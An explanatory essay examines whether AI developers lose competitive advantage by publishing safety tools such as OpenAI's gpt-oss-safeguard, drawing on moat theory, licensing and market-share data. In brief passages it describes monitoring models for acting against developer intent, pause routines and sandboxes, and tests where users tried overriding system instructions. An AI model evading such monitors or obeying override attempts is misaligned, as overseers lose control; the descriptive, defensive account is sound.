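# Does Publishing AI Safety Tools Cost a Developer Its Competitive Advantage?

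## What counts as safety infrastructure and what releasing it involves

Safety infrastructure is everything an AI developer builds around or into a model to prevent, detect or respond to harmful behaviour and misuse. It includes software filters, written rules, collections of tests, and the people who handle cases that software cannot settle. A safeguard is one working part of it, such as a filter on what users ask. The large developers of language models (the systems behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT) all run safeguards, and several have published some of theirs. Meta released a filter model called Llama Guard, Google released ShieldGemma, and OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard in October 2025.

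A firm that publishes its safety tools may give away an advantage over its rivals, because safeguards cost money to design and run, and a competitor who can download one does not have to build it. Whether it does depends on what customers will pay for, what rivals can take from the release, whether the release helps attackers, and what the firm gets in return. These all depend on what the firm releases, since "releasing a safeguard" can mean anything from posting a research paper to posting a file that anyone can run.

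### One request through a deployed system

A user might ask a chatbot how to grow a dangerous pathogen at home. The steps below follow OpenAI's descriptions of its products, and other developers may order or combine them differently.

The earliest safeguards are built in during training, before anyone uses the model. OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025) describes filtering sexual material involving children out of the training data, then training the model to follow the company's rules. OpenAI's main reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, also learn the safety policies directly so that they can check requests against them. A model trained this way may refuse the pathogen question or answer it in general terms, without the dangerous steps. It can also fail by helping when it should not or by refusing a biology student's innocent question.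 OpenAI reported in September 2026 that its new flagship, GPT-6 Astra, did better on both counts than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

Training does not always work, so a separate model, called a safety classifier, reads requests or answers and judges whether they break a rule. The first classifier has to be small and fast because it runs on a great deal of traffic while users wait. Developers tune it for high recall, so it misses few dangerous messages but flags many harmless ones. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), the company uses classifiers of this kind in biology and self-harm only to determine whether a message concerns the sensitive subject. For uploaded images, OpenAI compares each file's digital fingerprint, or hash, with those of known child abuse images, and runs a classifier from the organisation Thorn to catch images not yet catalogued.

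If the fast classifier flags the pathogen question, a slower reasoning model takes over. OpenAI's internal version, Safety Reasoner, checks the message against a written policy and sorts it into detailed categories that determine how the system should respond. Running the fast classifier first greatly reduces the number of messages the slower model has to process. Suppose a million messages arrive in a day and 500 of them are dangerous. If the fast classifier flags 20,000, including nearly all of the dangerous ones, about 39 in 40 flagged messages are harmless, but the slower model has 98% fewer messages to check.

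The model's answer also needs checking, because an innocent-looking question can draw a harmful reply. For image generation and the video generator Sora 2, Safety Reasoner evaluates the output step by step and blocks unsafe results during generation. Elsewhere, OpenAI sometimes runs the slow check asynchronously, so the user gets the answer without delay and the system can still intervene if the check finds a problem.

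The system also logs its decisions, and a useful log includes the reason for each one. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) gives the example of Osprey, an open-source rules engine that can store the rule that called the classifier, the policy category returned and the model's rationale. Osprey comes from ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools), a nonprofit that OpenAI helped found and that maintains free safety software for online platforms. Some monitoring covers the model instead of the user. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI runs checks in the background for signs that the model is acting against its instructions or its developer's intent, and these checks trigger alerts.

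Serious and ambiguous cases go to human reviewers. A reviewer may find that the pathogen question came from a novelist, or that the same account has asked it in thirty different wordings. In the second case, the firm can restrict or close the account. Some cases are also referred to law enforcement. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, reported that OpenAI made more than 200 such referrals in the third quarter of 2026. The company gave no baseline, so outsiders cannot tell whether that number is high or low for a service of its size. Regular reports are due to start in early 2027.

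Some safety infrastructure never handles customer requests. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out safeguards for models still in research and models used only by its own staff. These safeguards include sandboxes, which are sealed computing environments that limit what a model can access.

### The assets behind these steps

A firm that thinks about publishing has to decide asset by asset, since the steps above draw on very different things.

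Code moves messages between the layers, stores the logs and carries out the decision. Classifier weights are the numbers a classifier learned in training, and anyone who has them can run the classifier. Safety policies are the written rules that define a violation. The user guide includes a sample spam policy that gives every item two labels, one for whether the text is spam and one for whether it asks for spam. A request to write a sales message with ten links is labeled clean for its content and a violation for its purpose, while a plain advertisement for a shopping site gets the opposite labels. When OpenAI published a set of policies for teenage users in March 2026, it observed that even experienced teams often struggle to turn a broad safety goal into rules this precise.

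Labelled examples are messages that have been classified, usually by a person. Firms use them to train and test classifiers, and a traditional classifier needs thousands. A test suite is a collection of examples set aside for measurement. Practitioners call it a "golden set" when they treat its labels as the correct answers. Threat intelligence is knowledge of what abusers are currently trying, which a firm gains largely by investigating misuse of its own services.

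Staff routines determine who acts on an alert, how quickly and with what authority. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes one routine for its internal training runs. The monitoring system is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of surfacing a concern. If it finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Another developer could copy this rule from the published description, but to follow it would still need three teams on call with the authority to stop an expensive training run.

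### Degrees of release

A paper is the weakest form of release because it explains a method, and perhaps gives results, but leaves the reader to build the tool. Policy text is easy to share, and anyone with a capable model can apply it immediately. Code saves engineering time but does not include what a classifier learned in training. Releasing the weights provides the trained classifier itself, which recipients can run on their own machines, inspect and train further. Training data lets others do more, since they can rebuild the classifier, check the labels for errors or train a different classifier.

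A developer can also offer a free hosted service, keeping the classifier on its own computers and letting outsiders send text to it. OpenAI offers its Moderation API this way, and described it in a letter on US Senator Jeanne Shaheen's website as a free, public tool for checking both users' inputs and a model's answers. Customers can use the safeguard but cannot see its internals. The developer can change the service or shut it down, which it cannot do with weights it has released. ROOST emphasized this difference in *A new milestone for open source safety infrastructure and transparency* when it helped launch gpt-oss-safeguard, calling the model a permanent shared resource that nobody can withdraw.

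OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard under Apache 2.0, a widely used open-source licence. Anyone may use, modify and redistribute the material, including in commercial products, if they pass on the licence and existing notices and mark the files they have changed. Because the licence is not "copyleft", recipients don't have to publish their improvements, and a rival may build the model into a closed product. OpenAI advertises freedom from "patent risk" in the model card for *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b*, but this slightly overstates the protection, since the licence covers only patents held by contributors to the work. Neither the licence nor the usage policy OpenAI attached to the models requires it to release training data, so "open weights" is more accurate than "open source", although ROOST and OpenAI use both terms.

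Releasing a safeguard is a separate decision from releasing the model it protects. OpenAI published gpt-oss-safeguard but did not release the weights of GPT-5, its flagship model at the time. A firm could do the opposite and publish a powerful model without the filters it uses in its own products. A safeguard can also be used where there is no AI model to protect, such as to classify posts on a discussion forum.

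The separation is less clear when the safeguard is itself a language model. OpenAI made gpt-oss-safeguard by further training gpt-oss, a pair of general-purpose open-weight models, and users can still chat with the resulting models. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) advises against that use but reports tests of it. In those tests, the models refused forbidden requests about as well as the originals but were somewhat worse at following system instructions when a user tried to override them. The additional training included no extra biology or cybersecurity data, so OpenAI reasoned that its earlier estimates of the worst harm from gpt-oss still applied.

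### How gpt-oss-safeguard works

OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard on 29 October 2025 as a research preview, in two sizes with roughly 120 billion and 20 billion parameters (the learned numbers that make up a model). Both models handle only text.

The operator puts a policy in the slot that normally holds a chatbot's standing instructions, and the content to classify where the user's message would go. The model writes out its reasoning and then gives a verdict in the format the policy specifies, such as a bare 0 or 1, a category code, or a short record with the rule and a rationale. OpenAI suggests that a video-game forum, for example, could use the model to find posts about cheating. Its moderators might write a policy that defines cheating as using software that alters the game, allows strategy guides, and includes a few borderline posts with the right answers. If they later decide to tolerate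 cheats in single-player games, they edit a sentence, and the model applies the new rule to the next post.

The makers of a traditional classifier label thousands of examples under a policy and train a model on the labels. The model is not given the policy, so it has to learn the rule from what the flagged examples have in common. When the rule changes, the makers must retrain the classifier, typically on new or corrected labels, rather than edit a sentence in the policy. OpenAI recommends the reasoning approach for harms that change quickly, for subtle subjects, and for operators who have too few examples to train a classifier.

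Results depend a good deal on how well the operator writes the policy. The user guide recommends including four parts (instructions, definitions, criteria and examples) and warns against words such as "generally". Policies of 400 to 600 tokens (words or parts of words) worked best in early testing, although the model gave reasonable output with policies of about 10,000. Putting several policies into one prompt reduced accuracy by a small but meaningful amount.

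The design comes from Safety Reasoner, a model OpenAI uses in its own operations. OpenAI trained it with reinforcement learning, rewarding it when the labels it gave content under a policy matched those of human experts. OpenAI says that it often launches a new model under strict policies, uses a lot of computing power to have Safety Reasoner apply them, and adjusts them as it learns how people use the model. Changing a policy this way takes less time than retraining a classifier.

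OpenAI compared the released models with Safety Reasoner, with the untuned gpt-oss models and with gpt-5-thinking, then its leading reasoning model:

| Model | Internal test, all policies correct | 2022 moderation set (F1) | ToxicChat (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner (internal) | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
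| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% | 78.7% | 75.9% |

The internal test is hard because the model receives several policies at once and scores a point only if its verdict is right under every one. A classifier that was right 90% of the time on each of five unrelated policies would get all five right only 59% of the time, so a score near 50% does not mean the model is guessing. F1, the measure in the other two columns, combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of violations the model catches. ToxicChat is a public collection of queries that users put to an open-source chatbot.

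The specialised training added almost 14 points on the internal test for the larger model and more than 11 for the smaller one, enough to slightly outscore a much bigger general model. The version that OpenAI kept scored about six points higher still on that test. On the 2022 set the difference between the released and kept versions was not statistically significant, and on ToxicChat it was two points or less. The internal test may be closer to OpenAI's real workload, which would make the six-point gap more informative, but outsiders have no access to that test. They also cannot fully reproduce the score on the 2022 set, because OpenAI published the data but not the internal policies it used when running the models on it.

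OpenAI said that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, and may be the better choice for complex risks. It also said that the model's reasoning takes time and computing power, which makes it hard to apply to everything on a large platform. OpenAI deals with this as in the pathogen example, by running a fast classifier first and some checks in the background.

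Even with those savings, safeguards can use a lot of compute. In some OpenAI launches before October 2025, safety reasoning took as much as 16% of total compute. That is the top of a range for selected launches, and OpenAI gave neither an average nor a definition of the total. In August 2026, the company said that monitoring its internal training and evaluation runs took roughly 20% as much compute as the monitored inference (running the models). The two figures measure different things, so they do not show a trend. Both indicate that much of the cost of a safeguard comes from operating it, which a firm still has to pay for even if it downloads the weights for free.

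### What OpenAI published and what it kept

ROOST presented the release as access to a moderation model that OpenAI currently uses in its products. OpenAI's own wording was narrower: an open-weight implementation of an approach it had developed internally. The test results bear out the narrower version, since Safety Reasoner appears there as a separate model with different scores. Counting related releases before and since, the division looks like this:

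| Asset | Published | Kept |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier weights | gpt-oss-safeguard in both sizes | Safety Reasoner; the fast classifiers behind the hosted Moderation API |
| Safety policies | Usage policies, a sample policy, six policies for teenage users | The detailed policies that OpenAI's own classifiers apply |
| Labelled examples | The 2022 moderation set, a sample golden set, test files for the teen policies | The expert judgements behind Safety Reasoner |
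| Test suites | Scores and a short account of the method | The internal multi-policy test |
| Code | Prompt format and integration guide | The production system that joins the layers |
| Threat intelligence | Periodic reports | The underlying investigations |
| Staff routines | Outlines | Working procedures |

OpenAI describes Safety Reasoner as internal and its own published policies as incomplete. Its releases do not include most of the other entries on the right.

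Giada Pistilli and Lucie-Aimée Kaffee pointed out the gap within a week, in Hugging Face's *Toward Community-Governed Safety* (2025). They had little reason to look for faults, since Hugging Face hosts the models for download and was a partner in the launch. They welcomed the release but noted that the policies and examples that guide OpenAI's own systems remained closed. Transparency, they wrote, "has reached the technical layer, but not yet the normative one". An outsider can examine how the model applies a rule without learning which rules OpenAI applies to its own users or where it draws the line in doubtful cases. OpenAI's launch documents do not address whether this secrecy protects the safeguard from attackers or the business from rivals.

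On 24 March 2026 OpenAI published six policies for teenage users, covering graphic violence, graphic sexual content, harmful body ideals, dangerous activities and challenges, romantic or violent roleplay, and age-restricted goods. The *Teen Safety Policy Pack* pairs each policy with a file of labelled test cases, so that a developer who rewords a rule can measure the effect. The pack is also under Apache 2.0, and its policies work with other reasoning models as well as with gpt-oss-safeguard. Outsiders now have the rules and examples that Pistilli and Kaffee had found missing in general, but only for these six subjects.

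The teen-safety policies that OpenAI published are still not the rules it enforces. In *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026), OpenAI says that the policies draw on its internal experience but "do not reflect the full extent of OpenAI's internal policies or safeguards". It wrote them as a starting point for other developers to adapt. The Model Spec, OpenAI's public statement of how its models should behave, does cover the company's own products, but it describes intended behaviour and is not the rulebook that a classifier applies to a borderline message. OpenAI updated it on 29 October 2026. None of the posts listed on OpenAI's *Safety* news page between 7 October and 9 November 2026 has a title announcing the release of internal moderation policies. A week later, in *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*, OpenAI announced another detection tool,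 for child sexual abuse material, along with practical resources for developers.

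## What a moat is, and the argument that openness erodes it

A moat is a barrier that stops rivals from competing away a firm's above-normal profit. Fortune (2023) called the idea one of investor Warren Buffett's most famous theories. People who write about AI companies often use the word for any strength, but that definition is too loose to show whether a firm loses a moat when it publishes a safeguard.

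### Benefit and barrier

Hamilton Helmer, a strategy consultant and investor, gives a stricter test in his book *7 Powers* (2016), which the blog producing health (2025) excerpts. Helmer calls a lasting advantage "power" and says it requires both a benefit and a barrier. The benefit is a material gain in cash flow from higher prices, lower costs or less need to invest. The barrier prevents capable rivals from copying the benefit or competing it away. Helmer told Acquired (2020), a business podcast, that benefits appear every day, such as a new kind of coffee cup at Starbucks, but barriers are rare. A firm can therefore be very good at something and still have no moat if others can learn to do it.

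A temporary lead is not a moat either. Helmer calculates that the next three years account for only about 15% of the value of a company growing at 10% a year. A filter that keeps a developer eight months ahead may win it some contracts, but most of the company's value depends on what happens after rivals catch up.

Reputation is harder to classify. In Nurole's *Strategy* (2024), another podcast interview, Helmer pointed out that anyone can buy brand awareness with a Super Bowl advertisement. A brand becomes a moat when customers pay more for a product that is objectively the same as a competitor's, and Helmer thinks this takes well over a decade. In the book, he reports that Bayer aspirin sold on Amazon for 117% more per tablet than Kirkland, a store brand. He expects such premiums where customers fear a rare but terrible outcome, as with medicine, food and transport.

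AI safety may belong on that list. In Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky*, an analyst named Rolfes described safety as central to the brand of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and warned that failures could damage business customers' trust. But Anthropic raised its first major funding in 2021, so by Helmer's standard it has had little time to build a moat from its reputation.

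### Who profits from an innovation

In *Profiting from technological innovation* (1986), the economist David Teece asked why innovating firms often earn little from an invention while customers and imitators do well. He attributed this partly to how easily others can copy the invention and partly to who owns its complementary assets, which are the other things a firm needs to make money from it, such as factories, distribution and after-sales support.

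Patents and other legal rights can make copying hard, and so can tacit knowledge, which people cannot easily write down and have to pass on by demonstration. Teece's *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, a revised version of the paper, adds that trade secrets work only if a firm can sell its product without revealing the technology underneath. Its example of an innovation that is easy to protect is the formula for Coca-Cola syrup. Its example of one that is hard to protect is the simplex algorithm, a mathematical method for finding the best plan under constraints, which anyone who reads it can use. A safety classifier on the developer's own computers is more like the syrup, because customers get its effects without seeing inside it, but publishing the weights makes it more like the algorithm.

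Teece's main example is the CAT scanner, a machine that uses X-rays to produce cross-sectional images of the body. The British company EMI introduced it in the United States in 1973, and competitors could examine the machine and copy its essential features. Hospitals also needed training and servicing, which EMI was slow to provide. General Electric and another rival, Technicare, could already provide both and had a reputation among hospitals. EMI lost the lead within six years and left the business within eight. In 1979, its engineer Godfrey Hounsfield shared a Nobel Prize for the invention, and the collapse of the scanner business forced EMI to accept a takeover.

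A start-up that sells a single safety classifier and then publishes the weights would be in much the same position as EMI. A large AI developer is less exposed, since a rival that downloads its classifier does not also get its customers, its computing capacity or the people who respond to alerts. The large developer could also be in General Electric's position and profit from what a smaller firm released.

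Owning those assets does not guarantee a moat either. Teece counted the IBM PC among his winners because it sold well, with more than 500,000 shipped by the end of 1984. Helmer later agreed, in the Nurole interview, that IBM had manufactured, marketed and distributed it superbly. But the lasting profit lay in the microprocessor and the operating system, and IBM had essentially given both away. Strong early sales did not show whether IBM had a moat, and they would not show whether an AI developer has one.

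### Testing each asset

Helmer's test gives different results for the different parts of a developer's safety work:

| Asset | Possible benefit | Barrier against rivals | After publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Saves engineering time | Secrecy, though good engineers can write their own | Barrier gone |
| Classifier weights | Catch more abuse with fewer false alarms | Secrecy and the cost of training | Gone for the released version |
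| Safety policies | More consistent decisions | Secrecy, though users can infer some rules from refusals | Barrier gone |
| Labelled data | Trains and tests classifiers | Secrecy and the cost of expert labelling | Gone for the released examples, which also age |
| Live misuse data | Early warning of new attacks | A large number of users | Survives, since an archive does not include new attacks |
| Skilled staff | Build and adapt the whole system | Loyalty, contracts and shared experience | Survives while they stay |
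| Brand | Higher prices, easier sales | Years of consistent behaviour | Survives, and may grow |

Secrecy is the main protection for the first four assets, but live misuse data is also protected by the amount of traffic needed to collect it. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes campaigns by three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, to train their own models on Claude's answers. The campaigns used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. A small competitor could have Anthropic's detection code and still have too little traffic to ever see a pattern of that size. Even exclusive data is a moat only if customers pay for the resulting protection.

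Skilled staff count as a moat under Helmer's test only if the firm keeps some of the value they create. A film star may fill cinemas but takes most of the gain as salary, so the studio is no better off than its rivals. Helmer's counterexample is Pixar's core creative group. Pixar director John Lasseter turned down an offer to make films at Disney. Safety researchers who would join a rival for more money are more like the film star.

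A team's shared skills can be harder to copy than any document. Toyota let General Motors managers tour a plant that used its production system and question key staff. GM spent many millions of dollars copying the procedures it saw, but still could not match the results in the medium term. Even Toyota needed fifteen years to transfer the system to its suppliers. A developer's rules for handling alerts could be similarly hard to reproduce even after publication, though Toyota had refined its system for decades and AI safety teams are much younger.

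### The argument in four premises

The argument that a developer gives away its moat by publishing safeguards has four premises:

1. Customers pay more, or stay longer, because of better safeguards.
2. That advantage rests on the parts a release would reveal.
3. Rivals can absorb those parts sooner than they could build their own.
4. The resulting loss would exceed what the releasing firm gains.

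A simple formula shows how they fit together. Let *b* be the extra profit per year that better safeguards bring, and *r* the share of it that rests on the released parts. Let *S* be the number of years the lead would last under secrecy, and *P* the number of years it lasts after publication. Leaving aside interest rates, and treating the lead as ending all at once, the loss to rivals is:

loss = *b* × *r* × (*S* − *P*)

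Suppose better safeguards bring a firm $40 million a year, half of that depends on the classifier it plans to publish, and publication shortens its lead from eighteen months to six. The loss is $40 million × 0.5 × 1 year, or $20 million. If the release brings in $25 million by other means, the firm still gains $5 million overall. The loss is zero if customers do not care about safeguards (*b* = 0), if the release leaves out whatever gives the firm its advantage (*r* = 0), or if rivals would catch up just as quickly without the release (*S* = *P*).

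Cases where just one premise fails are easy to find. For example, a firm might publish an excellent detector for child abuse images that saves its rivals a year of work. If no customer chose the firm for its detector, none will leave because other firms have it too.

Customers may instead value a safeguard whose best parts the developer keeps private. When OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, it did not release Safety Reasoner or its detailed internal policies. If OpenAI's advantage comes from those, a rival cannot get it by downloading the released model.

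A release can also contain the valuable parts without saving rivals any time. If a large competitor already runs a comparable filter tuned to its own rules and products, adapting and testing the released one might take as long as improving its own.

Finally, a firm can lose its lead and still profit. The hosts of Acquired recalled that Google effectively paid phone makers to use its Android operating system, which it could afford because it earned its money from search. Some firms may even want rivals to copy their safeguards. *Two Anthropics*, an essay from 2026, describes Anthropic's "race to the top" strategy, in which a safety-minded company stays at the frontier partly so that it can publish safety practices and influence the rest of the industry.

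All four premises could well hold for the start-up that sells only a classifier, but for a large developer each needs evidence. If any of them is false, this argument fails, though the developer might still have other reasons to keep the safeguard private, such as the risk of helping attackers.

### Two early statements

In early April 2023 Luke Sernau, a senior engineer at Google, circulated an internal memo titled "We Have No Moat". After someone shared it on a public Discord server, Patel and Ahmad (2023) published it on 4 May in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*, adding that they disagreed with it. Sernau argued that open-source developers were overtaking Google and OpenAI. Meta's language model LLaMA had leaked in March, and within weeks outsiders were adapting it for about $100. One result was Koala, a chatbot from Berkeley. In a comparison with ChatGPT, people preferred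 Koala or had no preference more than half the time.

Sernau concluded that Google had "no secret sauce". He thought secrecy was pointless because researchers kept leaving for competitors and taking what they knew with them. He wanted Google to publish the weights of some small models and lead the open-source community, as it had with Android and the Chrome browser. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, told The Verge that he believed the memo was real but disagreed with its conclusions, according to a copy of the interview on the site techyes.

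The memo is mainly about models and mentions safeguards only briefly, as a commercial handicap. Sernau expected that people would not pay for a restricted model if a free, unrestricted one was comparable in quality. If he was right, the premise that customers pay for better safeguards is false.

In 2024, Michael Berthold argued nearly the opposite, that the infrastructure safeguarding a generative AI product was a massive competitive advantage. He argued that competitors with enough computing power could obtain or reproduce the other parts, namely the training code, the training data, the model's weights, and the code that runs the model. Early developers had used feedback from huge numbers of users to fix embarrassing failures while the public still forgave them. Late entrants had to catch up without that tolerance, and Berthold suspected that their safeguards were worse but their models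 were not. He thought publishing this infrastructure would make the rules transparent but would certainly hurt the firms that did so.

Berthold had a business interest in the question. He co-founded and ran KNIME, which gives away an open-source data analysis platform and sells commercial software around it. Such a company benefits when AI models become more open and interchangeable. He offered no measurements of how much of the quality gap came from safeguards. He also used "safeguards" broadly, to include fixes for nonsense and factual errors as well as for harmful answers. This explains part of the disagreement with Sernau, because customers may gladly pay for fewer errors and still dislike restrictions.

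His explanation also weakens his conclusion about publication. If the advantage comes from a continuing flow of user feedback, rivals get only the results so far from a release. They would save the work behind those results but still need their own users to find the next failures.

### What has happened since

Customers have paid for restricted models on a large scale. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic, which keeps Claude's weights private, had revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up about 45% in three months. This does not quite refute Sernau's prediction, which applied only where a free model was comparable in quality. *The Frontier Labs Are Selling You Inventory and Calling It a Moat* (State of AI, 2026) estimates that open-weight models were about six months behind the frontier in August 2026. Many customers evidently pay to have the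 better model now. The revenue figures do not show how much, if anything, they pay for its safeguards.

Sernau's expectation that small, cheap models would win has held up less well. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) put the world's AI computing power at the equivalent of about 20 million Nvidia H100 chips, funded by hundreds of billions of dollars of investment a year. By Mowshowitz's count, Anthropic alone had roughly $800 billion in computing commitments when it filed to go public in October. The technology analyst Benedict Evans argued that the leading labs have no moat "except access to capital", as Fortune (2025) reported. Publishing a safety classifier does not give away any of that capital.

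A technical lead looks more like a head start than a moat. State of AI found that prices for frontier models had fallen 99% in three years, which suggests that competition is passing much of the benefit on to customers. Silicon Continent's *Three theses on AI value capture* predicts that most of the profit will go to hardware suppliers and to businesses that use the models. This fits Teece's argument that when imitation is easy, profit tends to go to the owners of complementary assets.

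Competitors can also get around secrecy by training on a model's answers, a method Sernau only touched on. He mentioned that the makers of Vicuna, an early open chatbot, had trained it on ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online. Anthropic now describes this kind of copying as an industrial activity that has helped overseas laboratories keep pace with American ones. Its *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence of a 90 to 99 percent drop in the data copiers were collecting. If that drop lasts, a firm can restore some of the protection that secrecy gives, but it has to keep up its defenses.

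Anthropic says the copied models are unlikely to keep Claude's safeguards. Perhaps filters that run outside the model are hard to reproduce from its answers, in which case secrecy protects safeguards better than it protects capabilities. The competing laboratories may also not have wanted the safeguards. If so, a free safety classifier would have given them little they valued.

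## Whether customers pay for better safeguards

Publishing a safeguard can reduce a developer's profit only if the safeguard was earning some. An insurance company choosing a model for its claims chatbot might pay for better safeguards for several reasons. It may want fewer harmful outputs, such as dangerous medical advice to an injured customer. It may want evidence to show an auditor, such as test results, logs and a written account of who responds to alerts. It may also want a supplier with a trusted name, so its managers can defend the choice if something goes wrong.

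Customers can get fewer harmful outputs, audit records or a supplier with a strong reputation without getting the other two. A model might rarely produce a harmful reply but come without audit records, and a famous supplier might have mediocre filters. A rival that downloads a good published classifier may reduce its harmful outputs, but it still has to produce its own audit records and earn its own reputation.

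### What Anthropic tells investors

Anthropic is the developer most likely to profit from safety, since it has made safety central to its brand. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Fortune that the company had found "synergies" between its safety work and building models that appeal to businesses. "Businesses value trust and reliability," he said. Amodei is describing his own product, and reliability includes much more than preventing harm, such as whether a model's code runs.

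A prospectus should be more carefully worded, because a company that misleads investors in one can face lawsuits. Anthropic made its prospectus public in October 2026. The cover of *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the firm as a public benefit corporation, which must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people it affects and a stated public purpose. Anthropic says this structure is consistent with its commitment to AI safety. This description covers the company's governance but doesn't explain why customers buy Claude.

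According to Rijo (2026), in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*, Anthropic gives businesses two main reasons to choose Claude: Anthropic builds it to follow written rules about safety and honesty, and its newest model, Opus 5.5, costs customers about 40% less per task than Opus 5. Rijo calls the 40% one of the few concrete product figures in the filing and quotes no comparable figure for safety.

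Rijo also reports that employers pay less than $75 a month, on average, for each office worker who uses Claude Enterprise but does not write code. These workers get a model from the same safety-minded company as the programmers do, so the low figure suggests that spending depends mostly on how much work the model does. The filing lists several reasons a business might hold back, including confident wrong answers, changing usage limits, and the retirement of older models that customers have built on. These three are reliability problems, which a filter for dangerous requests would not fix.

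Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter of 2026, although its reputation for safety did not obviously change. This also suggests that the reputation was not enough to keep growth at its earlier pace. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown to a period of weaker practical quality in Anthropic's models. He says users disliked Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5, while OpenAI's Astra impressed them. He also mentions Anthropic's data retention terms for customers who use Fable, its most capable line, and a possible summer dip in business use. His explanation is one commentator's reading of a single quarter.

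### Market shares and what buyers say

The venture capital firm Menlo Ventures publishes the most-quoted estimates of which AI developers are winning business customers. Its report *2026: The State of Enterprise AI* (2026) estimates that Anthropic receives 55% of what businesses spend on API access, which lets a company's own software call a model, up from 40% a year earlier. The report supersedes Menlo's 2025 estimates of enterprise use, which were 32% for Anthropic and 25% for OpenAI. It draws on a survey of nearly 400 US business decision-makers in September 2026, according to the Chinese news report *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍* (岳, 2026). Menlo is an investor in Anthropic, so its figures need independent confirmation.

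Other measures produce different leaders. 方 (2026), in *Anthropic 領跑美國企業 AI 應用市場 佔比逾四成*, reported August figures from Ramp, a corporate card and invoice company that can see which AI suppliers its customers pay. Marshall (2026), in *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*, asked businesses which platform they mainly use to build AI agents, and 162 named one. A month later, VentureBeat (2026), in its *VB Pulse AI Infrastructure and Compute Report*, asked organisations with at least 100 employees whose AI they had in production.

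| Source | What it measures | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Menlo Ventures | Share of business API spending | 55% | 31% | 9% |
| 方, from Ramp data | Share of US businesses paying the supplier | 43.5% | 39.7% | – |
| Marshall | Main platform for building agents | 11% | 33% | 24% |
| VentureBeat | Share of businesses using it in production | – | 41% | 68% |

The rankings can all be correct and still differ. One software company that spends millions on coding agents changes Menlo's figure a lot but barely affects Ramp's, and the Google figure in the last row includes businesses that use Google's cloud. A reader could cite the first two rows to argue that the safest brand wins, or the third to argue the opposite.

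The rankings also do not show why buyers chose as they did. Menlo's explanation is that "money follows capability". Its partner Deedy Das, whom 岳 quotes, said that the most capable models receive the great majority of business spending and that no company's lead is permanent. Menlo is an investor in Anthropic, so it would have had good reason to credit safety if its data had supported that. In June, the research firm PitchBook (2026) gave Anthropic 9.0 out of 10 for the durability of its moat, citing a coding benchmark on which Claude Opus 4.8 led OpenAI's GPT-5.5 by 69.2% to 58.6%. Menlo estimates that coding, the largest category, accounts for $34 billion of the $77.3 billion a year that businesses spend on AI applications.

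Price matters too, but buyers do not simply choose the cheapest model. According to 岳, US businesses paid an average of about $0.70 per million tokens for closed models, more than five times the $0.13 they paid for open ones. Open models accounted for 19% of the tokens but only 4% of the spending, a difference that the price gap explains almost exactly. Some of the premium for closed models could be payment for safeguards, but it also covers greater capability, customer support and the convenience of not running the model oneself.

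In VentureBeat's September survey, 23% of businesses named token prices as a factor in choosing AI infrastructure, up from 11% in August. In the same survey, 27% of respondents could not say with confidence which of their models were open-weight. A safety auditor would want to know that early, because a business that runs an open-weight model usually has to operate the safeguards itself. Many buyers do not yet seem to prioritize assurance that they can show an auditor.

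No public evidence shows how much customers value safety separately from coding ability and price. A developer could measure this by offering the same model at the same price with two levels of safeguards and comparing sales. A survey firm could ask buyers to choose between hypothetical products that differ in one feature at a time, a standard way to estimate what they would pay for a car's airbags or a phone's battery life. Until someone publishes such a test, the claim that safeguards bring in extra revenue is plausible but unmeasured.

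### Safeguards sold on their own

Where firms sell safeguards separately, their prices show that basic content moderation is cheap. OpenAI gives its Moderation API away, which limits what anyone else can charge for a similar service. In December 2024, Amazon Web Services cut the price of the content filters in its hosted safeguard service, Bedrock Guardrails, from $0.75 to $0.15 per 1,000 units of text, each up to 1,000 characters long. At the lower price, checking a million short messages costs $150. Amazon could still charge something while OpenAI charged nothing, perhaps because Amazon's filters work with models from many developers and customers can adjust them. But the 80% cut suggests that Amazon's competitive advantage was limited, since a seller with a strong one does not usually have to lower its price that much.

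Security companies have been buying firms that protect AI systems. In 2025 Palo Alto Networks bought Protect AI, Check Point agreed to buy Lakera, and F5 agreed to pay $180 million for CalypsoAI. In March 2026 OpenAI announced that it would buy Promptfoo, which makes open-source software for finding security flaws in AI applications. Promptfoo had already published its main tool, which suggests that a safety firm can do so and still have something to sell. However, an acquisition shows what the buyer expects to earn, not what customers already pay, and the price may be mostly for the staff.

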